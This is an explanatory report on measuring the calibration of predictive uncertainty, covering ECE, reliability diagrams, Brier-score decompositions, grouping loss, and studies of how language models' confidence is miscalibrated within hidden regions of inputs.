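# Local and global calibration of predictive uncertainty

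## What does it mean for an uncertainty estimate to be reliable?

Predictive uncertainty is a model's estimate of how wrong its prediction may be. A weather service gives a chance of rain, a diagnostic model gives the probability of a disease, and a model that estimates blood pressure may give a margin of error. Such an estimate is reliable, or *calibrated*, when it agrees with what happens. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on 200 days and it rains on about 140 of them, her 70% forecasts are calibrated. If it rains on only 100 of them, her forecasts are too high, because it rained on 50% of those days.

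Checking whether a predicted probability is reliable requires a set of cases, because on any one day it either rains or stays dry. The choice of set is the *scale of assessment*, and it can change the result. A model's probabilities may be right on average over a whole test set but wrong for a particular class, patient group or kind of question.

### Probabilities, standard deviations and intervals

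Uncertainty comes in several forms, and each needs its own test. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on signals from photoplethysmography, the optical technique that smartwatches and finger clips use to track the pulse. One task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from a 25-second recording. The answer is yes or no, so the uncertainty is a class probability, say 0.8 for fibrillation. The *confidence* is the probability the model gives to its own answer, here 0.8. Another task was to estimate blood pressure. A network might output 120 mmHg with a standard deviation of 8, or a 95% prediction interval from 104 to 136. These are equivalent if the errors follow a bell curve, because about 95% of values then lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Otherwise,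 converting one to the other introduces error, which carries over to any comparison between methods that relies on the conversion.

For class probabilities the usual definition is the rain forecaster's. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat Y$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence,

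$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A prediction's stated standard deviation, $u$, describes the likely size of its error, $E$. The loosest test of reliability is whether the mean of $E^2$ matches the mean of $u^2$. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, objects that this test ignores which error belongs to which uncertainty, and prefers to divide each error by its uncertainty first. The ratio $Z = E/u$ is the z-score, and the mean of $Z^2$ should be close to 1. Suppose two blood pressure predictions have stated standard deviations of 2 and 6 mmHg, and their errors are 6 and 2 mmHg respectively. The mean squared error and the mean variance are both 20, so they match exactly. But the z-scores are 3 and 1/3, and their mean square is about 4.6, because the prediction with the smaller uncertainty had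 the larger error.

Intervals are the simplest uncertainty estimates to check. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called the *coverage*, and for 95% intervals it should be 95%. Coverage does not measure how far an interval misses, so a miss of 1 mmHg counts the same as a miss of 40 mmHg.

### Four scales of assessment

All of these tests compare averages over a group of cases. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, make the choice of group explicit. For a yes-or-no outcome, with $p(x_i)$ the stated probability for case $i$ and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, the calibration error of a group $I$ is

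$$c(I) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \bigl(p(x_i) - y_i\bigr).$$

A positive value means that the stated probabilities in the group were too high on average. There are four main ways to group cases, and the choice affects what we can conclude about a model from this value.

1. The whole test set. Average confidence should equal the share of correct answers, the mean of $Z^2$ should be near 1, and 95% of all the 95% intervals should contain the true value. For intervals this is *marginal coverage*.
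2. Cases sorted by stated confidence or uncertainty. Answers with a confidence of 0.6 should be right 60% of the time, answers with 0.9 should be right 90% of the time, and so on. For numerical predictions Pernot calls this *consistency*: errors match the stated uncertainty where it is small and also where it is large.
3. Cases sorted by group, class or region of inputs, such as men and women, or clean and noisy recordings. For numerical predictions Pernot's term is *adaptivity*, and for intervals the matching idea is *conditional coverage*.
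4. The single case. The stated probability should equal the true probability for that one input. This is *individual calibration*.

Here, *global calibration* means calibration measured over all test cases together, either as one average or with the cases sorted by stated confidence or uncertainty. *Local calibration* means calibration measured within groups or regions of similar inputs.

A model calibrated at every level of confidence, or within every group of a partition, is also calibrated on average over the whole set. The reverse does not hold, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. A model can also be calibrated at every level of confidence without being calibrated in every group. Pernot points out that consistency and adaptivity coincide only when the stated uncertainty rises or falls steadily with the input feature. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*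 (2026) searches for regions of inputs where a model over- or under-predicts, but warns that opposite errors can still cancel inside such a region because even a local check is an average.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, fit the whole range into one definition. Let $\Phi$ be a rule that assigns every input $x$ to a group. The model is calibrated with respect to $\Phi$ if the probability it gives to each class $y$ equals the frequency of that class in the group:

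$$f_y(x) = P\bigl(y \mid \Phi(x)\bigr).$$

If $\Phi$ puts everything in one group, only a model that always outputs the base rate, the overall frequency of each class, satisfies the definition. If $\Phi$ groups inputs by the model's highest class probability, the result is confidence calibration. If every input is its own group, the model must output the true probability for each input. The definition requires the same prediction for all members of a group, so it is stricter than comparing averages.

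A classifier can be calibrated at each stated probability and still be wrong about individual cases. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, imagines a classifier that gives 10,000 people a probability of having some disease. If it is calibrated, 30% of the people given a probability of 30% have the disease. But half of those people could have a true risk of 10% and the other half a true risk of 50%. Gruber distinguishes two conditions. The first is that the prediction should match the probability of the target given the *prediction*, and the second is that it should match the probability of the target given the *input*. The second is much harder to achieve, and also harder to check, because a test set rarely holds more than one case with exactly the same input.

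Höltgen and Williamson tentatively suggest that sorting forecasts by stated probability became the norm partly by accident. Until well into the 1970s, most research on probabilistic forecasts appeared in meteorology journals. The forecasters were people who gave probabilities in steps such as 10%. Evaluators had the forecasts and the weather but not the information behind the forecasts, so they could only group days by stated probability. Machine learning adopted this practice even though its test sets contain the inputs.

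### Conflicting names

Authors differ in what they mean by "local", "global" and "adaptive". Bench and colleagues use "global" only for reliability over the whole test set, and call a measure "local" if it sorts predictions into bins by the size of the stated uncertainty. The expected calibration error, the most common calibration measure, is local by that definition. Their overview of metrics labels it local, but they report its results under the heading "Global evaluation". In this report it is a global measure, because each of its bins mixes patients of every kind.

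The term "adaptive" is even more confusing. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) uses it in *adaptive calibration error* to describe the bins, whose edges are adjusted so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. This error doesn't measure adaptivity to inputs, so a model can have a low adaptive calibration error and poor adaptivity.

In conformal prediction, a family of methods for building intervals, "calibration" often means a step in the procedure rather than a property of the result. *ConformaDecompose* (2026) uses "global calibration" to mean setting a single error threshold from all the held-out cases.

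### Expected calibration error and reliability diagrams

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the comparison at each level of confidence into one number. *VOLTA* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with making it popular for neural networks. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width and put each of the $n$ predictions into the bin that contains its confidence. For each bin $B_m$, compute the share of correct answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

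$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a classifier makes predictions on 1,000 test cases, which we group by confidence into bins of width 0.2. No confidence is below 0.4, so only three bins contain cases.

| Confidence bin | Cases | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 400 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
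| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.08, so confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average. The same predictions look perfectly calibrated when pooled, because average confidence is 0.74 and 740 of the 1,000 answers are correct. The classifier's confidence is too low when it is unsure and too high when it is sure, and these equally common errors cancel out in the pooled average. Guo and colleagues also describe a *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters more than the average. Here it is 0.10.

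A *reliability diagram* plots the same bins, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal shows overconfidence, since fewer answers were right than the confidence implied, and a point above it shows underconfidence. In the example, the left point lies above the diagonal, the middle one on it and the right one below it. The diagram is more useful than the ECE alone for correcting the model, because the ECE doesn't show the direction of each gap.

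As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds. If the middle bin held 960 of the 1,000 cases and the other two held 20 each, the three points would not move, but the ECE would be 0.004. The diagram is therefore hard to interpret without a histogram of confidence beside it.

Nixon and colleagues point out that ECE can miss miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. The middle bin above would have no gap if half its cases had a confidence of 0.62, half had 0.78, and both halves were right 70% of the time. ECE also uses only the probability of the chosen answer, so Nixon and colleagues recommend measures that check the probability of each class separately.

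### Sharpness and proper scoring rules

A low calibration error does not make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. Her calibration error is zero, but her forecasts don't help anyone plan a particular day because they are the same for rainy days and dry ones.

She lacks *sharpness*. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a forecasting method sharp if its prediction intervals are on average shorter than those of a naive forecast, such as one based on the long-run climate. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) give the later and better-known statement in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, where the aim of forecasting is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes.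 Sharpness has no value without calibration, because anyone can be sharp by stating 0% or 100% every day.

*Proper scoring rules* reward both at once. A scoring rule gives a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. The oldest well-known example is the *Brier score*, which dates from 1950. For yes-or-no events it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

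$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. To see that the score is proper, let the true chance of rain be $q$ and the stated chance $p$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the squared term is zero only when $p = q$, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

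Suppose the true chance of rain in the town is 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half. The forecaster who always says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster, who can tell the two kinds of day apart and says 10% and 50%, scores 0.17. A third can also tell them apart but exaggerates, saying 0% and 60%, and scores 0.18. He is miscalibrated but still beats the perfectly calibrated base-rate forecaster, because telling the days apart lowers his score by more than exaggerating raises it.

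The Brier score splits into three parts. The exaggerator's 0.18 is a calibration penalty of 0.01, minus a reward of 0.04 for separating wet days from dry ones, plus 0.21 for the unpredictability of rain in that town. Gruber extends this kind of split to proper scores in general and calls the middle term sharpness. Forecasters usually call it resolution, and unlike sharpness in the 2007 sense, it depends on the outcomes as well as the forecasts. A better Brier score therefore does not prove better calibration. The same is true of two other widely used proper scores: the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole predicted distribution with the observed number.

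### Where the estimates come from

The methods that Bench and colleagues compared fall into two families. In one, the uncertainty estimate comes from how the network is built, trained or run.

- A single network's own probabilities are the cheapest option. A last step called the softmax turns the network's raw scores into class probabilities that sum to 1; for numerical predictions, the network outputs a mean and a variance.
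- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random part of the network and repeats the prediction many times, 50 in this comparison. The spread of the answers adds to the stated uncertainty.
- Deep ensembles train several copies of the same network from different random starting points, here five, and combine their outputs. Where the copies disagree, the uncertainty grows.
- Quantile regression trains a network to output chosen percentiles of the possible values, for instance the 16th and the 84th, which together form a prediction interval.

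A single network's probabilities can be poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a small image classifier of an older design was close to its accuracy, while a much deeper and more accurate classifier was substantially overconfident. Not every modern design has this problem. *VOLTA* cites tests in which vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, two newer families of image classifier, were highly accurate and well calibrated.

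The other family leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its output with held-out data, cases that played no part in training.

- Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by one number, $T$, before the softmax. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88; with $T = 2$ it drops to 0.73. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does the accuracy. For numerical predictions the equivalent is to multiply every variance by one factor.
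- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down, from stated values to observed ones. If events with a raw probability of 0.9 happened 75% of the time, 0.9 becomes 0.75. The steps can be coarse: Pernot examined 13,885 predictions of molecular energies after such an adjustment and found only 138 distinct uncertainty values.
- Venn-ABERS prediction fits two isotonic regressions for each new case, one on the assumption that the true answer is yes and one on the assumption that it is no. The two results bound the probability.
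- Conformal prediction sizes intervals, or sets of possible classes, from held-out errors. In its simplest form, if 95% of the held-out blood pressure errors are below 18 mmHg, every new prediction gets an interval of plus or minus 18. Other versions let the width vary from case to case. As long as new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, the procedure guarantees the promised marginal coverage however poor the underlying model is, though a poor model pays for it with wide intervals.

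## How can a model be calibrated overall and wrong for whole groups of cases?

Suppose a model answers 500 medical exam questions about anatomy and 500 about drug doses, and states 70% confidence in every answer. It gets 450 of the anatomy questions right (90%) but only 250 of the dosage questions (50%). Overall, 700 of its 1,000 answers are correct, which matches the stated 70%. Every answer falls into the same confidence bin, so the ECE is 0 and the reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal.

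But at 70% confidence, the model is underconfident by 20 percentage points on anatomy and overconfident by 20 points on doses. A pharmacist who asks only about doses sees "70%" next to answers that are right half the time.

Exposing the problem requires a second piece of information about each question, here its subject. More data would not help, because a million questions in the same proportions would still give an ECE of 0. Narrower bins would not help either, because they cannot separate answers that all have the same confidence.

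### The miscalibration field

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, give a name to the error at each single input. With $f(x)$ the stated confidence for input $x$ and $\eta(x)$ the true probability that the answer is correct, the *miscalibration field* is

$$\delta(x) = \eta(x) - f(x).$$

A positive value means the model is underconfident, and a negative value means it is overconfident. This sign convention is the opposite of the one for the group error $c(I)$ in the previous section, which was positive when stated probabilities were too high. In the example, if all questions within each subject are equally hard for the model, the field is +0.2 at every anatomy question and −0.2 at every dosage question.

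The ECE depends on this field only through averages. Take all inputs with a stated confidence of $p$. The model's accuracy on them is the average of $\eta(x)$, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is

$$E[\eta(X) \mid f(X) = p] - p = E[\delta(X) \mid f(X) = p].$$

Each gap in a reliability diagram is therefore the average of the field over inputs with equal confidence, or nearly equal confidence if the bins are wide. The ECE takes absolute values only after this averaging, so positive and negative errors cancel. A model has an ECE of 0 whenever the field averages to zero at each confidence level, even if the field is large at individual inputs.

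### Grouping loss

The Brier score does register these errors, because it is a proper score. It is possible to calculate how much of the score comes from errors that cancel. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, build on a three-part split that they credit to a 2015 paper by Kull and Flach. It uses three probabilities for each case:

- $S$, the probability the model states;
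- $Q$, the true probability given the input;
- $C$, the average of $Q$ over all cases with the same $S$, which is what the model would state after perfect recalibration.

In the example $S$ and $C$ are both 0.7, while $Q$ is 0.9 for anatomy and 0.5 for doses.

Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a given input, the expected squared error is $(S-Q)^2 + Q(1-Q)$, by the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. Now write $S - Q$ as $(S - C) + (C - Q)$ and square it. This gives two squares and a cross term, $2(S-C)(C-Q)$. Among cases with the same $S$, the factor $S-C$ is constant and $C-Q$ averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is

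$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

In the example, the calibration loss is 0 and the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The irreducible loss is 0.17, the average of 0.09 for anatomy and 0.25 for doses. The total is 0.21, while a model that assigned 90% to anatomy and 50% to doses would score 0.17. Perez-Lebel and colleagues sum the Brier score over both classes, right and wrong, which doubles all these figures. The rain forecaster who said 30% every morning also had a grouping loss of 0.04.

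Grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among cases with the same stated probability. The calibration loss and the grouping loss add up to the mean square of the miscalibration field. A reliability diagram can show the calibration loss but not the grouping loss.

High accuracy does not rule out grouping loss. A yes-or-no classifier makes the best possible decisions as long as its predicted probability is on the same side of 50% as the true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier that outputs only 0.2 or 0.7 and is calibrated at both values. Its output is always on the correct side of 50% but differs from the true probability at every input.

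Ordinary recalibration doesn't remove grouping loss either. For a yes-or-no prediction, temperature scaling and isotonic regression adjust a stated probability based only on its value. Anatomy and dosage answers both start at 0.7, so they move to the same new value, and the gap between their accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 remains. Isotonic regression can increase the loss, because it can merge neighbouring confidence levels whose true probabilities differ.

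### Measuring the hidden errors

Nobody can compute grouping loss directly, because the true probability of a single case is unknown. In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues introduced a way to estimate a lower bound by dividing cases with the same stated confidence into regions based on their features. Suppose the cases with a confidence of 0.7 are split into two equally large regions, and the model is right 60% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The true probabilities must vary by at least that much, so the grouping loss at this confidence is at least 0.01. The bound misses any variation inside a region, so badly chosen regions make it too low to be useful.

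The method subtracts two effects that inflate the raw estimate. Accuracy varies between small regions by chance, and a wide confidence bin mixes cases whose accuracy should differ because their confidence differs. The researchers chose the regions by fitting a decision tree to the last internal layer of each network on one half of the data. They measured accuracy on the other half so that chance patterns in the first half would not affect the result.

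They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ImageNet-R, which shows objects as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. One of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated after isotonic regression but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they found little or no grouping loss.

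The same contrast appeared in BART, a language model trained to recognise five topics of questions from Yahoo Answers. Tests found no evidence of grouping loss on those topics, but clear signs of it on five new ones. A model may therefore look well calibrated on a test set that resembles its training data, and the errors may appear only on new kinds of input.

*Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kelly and Smyth, 2022) measures calibration with respect to a variable that a user cares about, such as age. Its *variable-based calibration error* works like the ECE, but bins cases by age, for example, instead of by confidence. The variable does not have to be an input to the model.

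One example is a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease, trained and tested on 70,000 patient records. After recalibration with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.74% and its reliability diagram was close to the diagonal. When the patients were sorted by age, the calibration error was 2.04%. The model was underconfident by five points or more for younger patients and significantly overconfident for older ones.

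The discrepancy was larger for a network that predicts from 1994 US census records whether someone earns over $50,000 a year.

| Income model | ECE | Calibration error by age |
|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 20.67% | 20.67% |
| After recalibration by confidence | 1.65% | 9.59% |

The two errors were identical at first because the network was overconfident at every level of confidence and at every age. When all the gaps between confidence and accuracy have the same sign, none of them cancel, and both errors equal average confidence minus accuracy. Recalibration lowered the network's confidence by a similar amount at all ages, although its accuracy varied a lot with age. That left it overconfident for people between 35 and 65 and underconfident for everyone else. At the worst age the gap was about 23 points.

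Kelly and Smyth also proved that a classifier with $K$ classes can have an ECE of 0 while its variable-based error approaches $0.5 - 1/(2K)$. This limit is 25 percentage points for two classes and close to 50 for many classes.

A model can also have no variable-based error and still be wrong at particular confidence levels. For example, a yes-or-no classifier might have confidence near 50% for half the cases and near 100% for the other half, in the same mix at every age, but be right 75% of the time at both confidence levels and every age. Its average confidence matches its accuracy at every age, so the variable-based error is 0, but the ECE is about 25 points. Sorting by either confidence or the variable can hide errors that depend on the other, so both checks are needed.

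Not every model has a large hidden error. A model that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative had an ECE of 1.73% after recalibration, and its calibration error by review length was only 0.37%.

### Numerical predictions

For numerical predictions, the stated standard deviation $u$ plays the part of confidence. In terms of the z-score $Z = E/u$, Pernot writes consistency and adaptivity as

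$$\langle Z^2 \mid u = \sigma\rangle \simeq 1 \ \text{ for all } \sigma \quad \text{(consistency)},$$
$$\langle Z^2 \mid X = x\rangle \simeq 1 \ \text{ for all } x \quad \text{(adaptivity)},$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average and $X$ is a feature of the input.

A model can be consistent without being adaptive. Suppose a model assigns a standard deviation of 8 mmHg to every blood pressure prediction. Its root-mean-square error is 5.7 mmHg for patients under 50 and 9.8 mmHg for an equal number of older patients. The mean of $Z^2$ is then about 0.5 for the younger group and 1.5 for the older one, which average to 1. The model is consistent because 8 mmHg is the only uncertainty it assigns, and that matches its errors over all patients. It is not adaptive because that uncertainty is too large for younger patients and too small for older ones.

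Adaptivity to a feature doesn't imply consistency either. Suppose typical errors are 6 mmHg for everybody, and the model predicts an uncertainty of 4.9 mmHg for a random half of each age group and 8.5 mmHg for the other half. The mean of $Z^2$ is then 1.5 in the first half and 0.5 in the second. These average to 1 within each age group, so the model passes a calibration check by age but fails one by predicted uncertainty.

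This second failure can happen only because age is a small part of the input. If the input alone determined the stated uncertainty, and errors matched that uncertainty at every complete input, the predictions would also be consistent. No real test can check every complete input, so Pernot recommends testing both consistency and calibration across input features.

Pernot's main example is the previous section's set of 13,885 recalibrated atomisation energies, which are the energies needed to break molecules into separate atoms. The mean of $Z^2$ over the whole set was 0.96, very close to the ideal of 1, and the errors showed no overall tendency to be positive or negative.

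To look beyond the average, he sorted the molecules into 100 equal bins, first by stated uncertainty and then by two other features, molecular mass and the fraction of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen). Both features are only weakly related to the stated uncertainty, so binning by them can reveal miscalibration that binning by uncertainty misses. For each bin he computed a 95% confidence interval for the mean of $Z^2$ and checked whether it contained 1. If the model were perfectly calibrated, about 95 of the 100 intervals should contain 1.

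| Molecules sorted by | Share of bins whose interval contains 1 |
|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | 86% |
| Molecular mass | 60% |
| Fraction of heteroatoms | 62% |

The 86% is a mild failure at most, because each bin holds only about 139 molecules and, according to Pernot, nominal 95% intervals from samples of that size may contain the true value only about 90% of the time. That shortfall is too small to explain the 60%. The failures by mass also follow a pattern. Most are for molecules lighter than 120 daltons, where the mean of $Z^2$ is about 0.5, so the stated uncertainties are about 1.4 times too large. For molecules heavier than the most common masses (around 125 to 130 daltons), the stated uncertainties are slightly too small.

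Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, calls overestimated uncertainty wasteful and underestimated uncertainty potentially dangerous. Overestimating uncertainty for light molecules is wasteful because a chemist might repeat a computationally demanding calculation when the prediction was already good enough.

### Searching for miscalibrated regions

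Kelly and Smyth's test and Pernot's both require someone to choose a variable in advance, so they can miss errors that follow a pattern nobody thought to test. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead estimate the miscalibration field from the data, without any list of groups.

1. For each training case, subtract the confidence from the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. At a confidence of 0.7 this residual is +0.3 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. A single residual is mostly noise, but the average over many similar cases estimates the field.
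2. Represent each input by the language model's internal state after it has read the question. A small neural network, $\phi$, converts this state into a point in a new space with 128 dimensions.
3. Estimate the field at any input $x$ by averaging the residuals $r_i$ of the training cases, with more weight on those that are close to $x$ in the new space:

$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_i\, r_i}{\sum_i K_i}, \qquad K_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

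4. Train $\phi$ to make the average of $\hat\delta(x)^2$ as large as possible. If $\phi$ puts overconfident and underconfident cases next to each other, their residuals cancel and the estimate is near zero. The way to raise the average is to move them apart.

If $\phi$ isolated every training case from all others, each estimate would equal that case's own residual, and the average in this objective would be large but meaningless. To prevent this, the training penalises neighbourhoods whose weights add up to less than 20. The researchers choose the two remaining settings, the kernel width $\sigma$ and the strength of the penalty, by adding the estimated field to the confidence on separate validation data and selecting the values that give the best Brier score.

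The first tests of the method used artificial data, where the true field is known. In one dataset with three clusters of points, the model was overconfident in one cluster, underconfident in another and calibrated in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, even though the method was not given the cluster labels.

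### Twelve language models on four data sets

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then studied 12 language models on four data sets. The models come from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families and have 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three data sets consist of multiple-choice questions: MedMCQA has medical exam questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. For these, the confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen letter. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot replies and records which one a person preferred. For this data set, the confidence is the probability the model gives that the person preferred the first reply.

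For each of the 48 pairs of model and data set, they estimated the field and selected two slices of the test data, an overconfident one where the estimate was below −0.05 and an underconfident one where it was above +0.05. They then computed a smoothed ECE for each slice and for the whole test set. The main result is the gap in smoothed ECE between the worse slice and the whole set.

The gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 pairs. It was largest, at about 0.13, for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF. The reliability diagram for that pair showed only moderate miscalibration, and the data set's own division into helpful and harmless conversations did not reveal the opposing errors. Many other pairs had no such structure. In 19 of the 48, the 95% interval for the gap included zero. Some models were overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, so the overall figure describes them well.

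They report that in the 18 pairs with a large gap, the worst slice held 41% of the test cases on average, but the slice sizes they list for those pairs average about 26% and range from under 1% to 48%. By either figure, most of these slices are too large to dismiss as rare exceptions.

Any search for the worst region will find some apparent miscalibration, even in pure noise. To measure how much, the researchers shuffled the labels of six pairs 20 times, which destroys any real pattern, and repeated the whole search after each shuffle.

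| Data set | Model | Gap | Average gap with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The gap was larger in the real data than in the shuffled data every time, so the regions are not just noise. But for Qwen3-8B the search found a gap of 0.063 in shuffled data, which is above the 0.06 threshold, so the count of 18 may include some pairs whose gap comes partly from the search. This check covered only pairs whose fields varied a moderate amount or a lot. For the same six pairs, retraining from different random starting points produced fields that had correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 with each other.

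Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both improved calibration on the test data as a whole. Within the slices their effect was inconsistent, and they often worsened calibration for cases that had been well calibrated. This is expected, because both methods adjust predictions using only their confidence. If a model is overconfident on average, they lower its confidence everywhere, including where it was already right or too low. A correction based on the estimated field reduced the error in both slices, and its advantage over isotonic regression was greatest where the field varied most.

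In several model families, the field varied more in the larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that abilities improve unevenly as models grow, so confidence comes to match accuracy in some domains but not in others. The worst-slice gap grows with model size only in some cases. For Qwen3 on HH-RLHF, it rises steadily from 0.083 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.132 at 8 billion, but for Llama on MMLU, it is largest for the middle-sized model.

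All 12 are base models, which have not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers chose them because this training can damage calibration, and because base models' confidence covers a wider range, which makes patterns easier to see. The results describe small models that few people use directly, so they may not apply to commercial assistants.

### Errors within a topic

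Sorting questions by topic may not be enough to check a language model's local calibration. Each of the regions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro contained a mixture of subjects.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case that closely resembles the 90/50 example. They used a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a separate predictor that estimates the probability that each answer is correct. They had already calibrated the predictor within every topic. It looked accurate on computer-security questions with a predicted probability between 70% and 80%, where its average prediction was 76.1% and the model answered 74.7% correctly. They then split the answers to these questions by whether the written reasoning had considered several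 plausible answers.

| Computer-security answers | Average prediction | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other answers | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The samples are small. The last row has 53 answers, and the percentages imply 34 in the row above it. The example also covers only one topic and one range of confidence, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

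The pattern did recur, though, in all six MMLU topics examined. Among answers with an initial confidence of 90% or more, a predictor calibrated only overall was too optimistic when the written reasoning expressed uncertainty and too pessimistic when it did not.

Fedorova and colleagues also compared Brier scores on new questions from four data sets. Calibrating the predictor within groups defined by reasoning as well as topic lowered the score by 4.5% to 15.0%, compared with topic groups alone. Reasoning groups alone gave a better score than topic groups alone on every data set except PopQA, a set of factual questions, where topic groups gave the better score.

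### Stated confidence on hard and easy questions

Assistants can also state a confidence in words or numbers when a user asks for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

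This overall overconfidence of 9 points is an average of errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they were right only 58.6% of the time. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*. A simple explanation is that confidence falls as questions get harder, but less than accuracy does.

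Question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a question set whose difficulty they could control. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the true probability for each guess. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

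The overall result of such a test depends on its mix of questions. The models are overconfident by about 25 points on the one-year questions and underconfident by about 12 points on the 20-year ones. A test with two 20-year questions for every one-year question would therefore show almost no average error. A reliability diagram would still show much of the problem, because the models gave lower confidence to the harder questions. LifeEval differs in this respect from the 90/50 example, where confidence was the same for both subjects.

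The five models that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the other six. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest.

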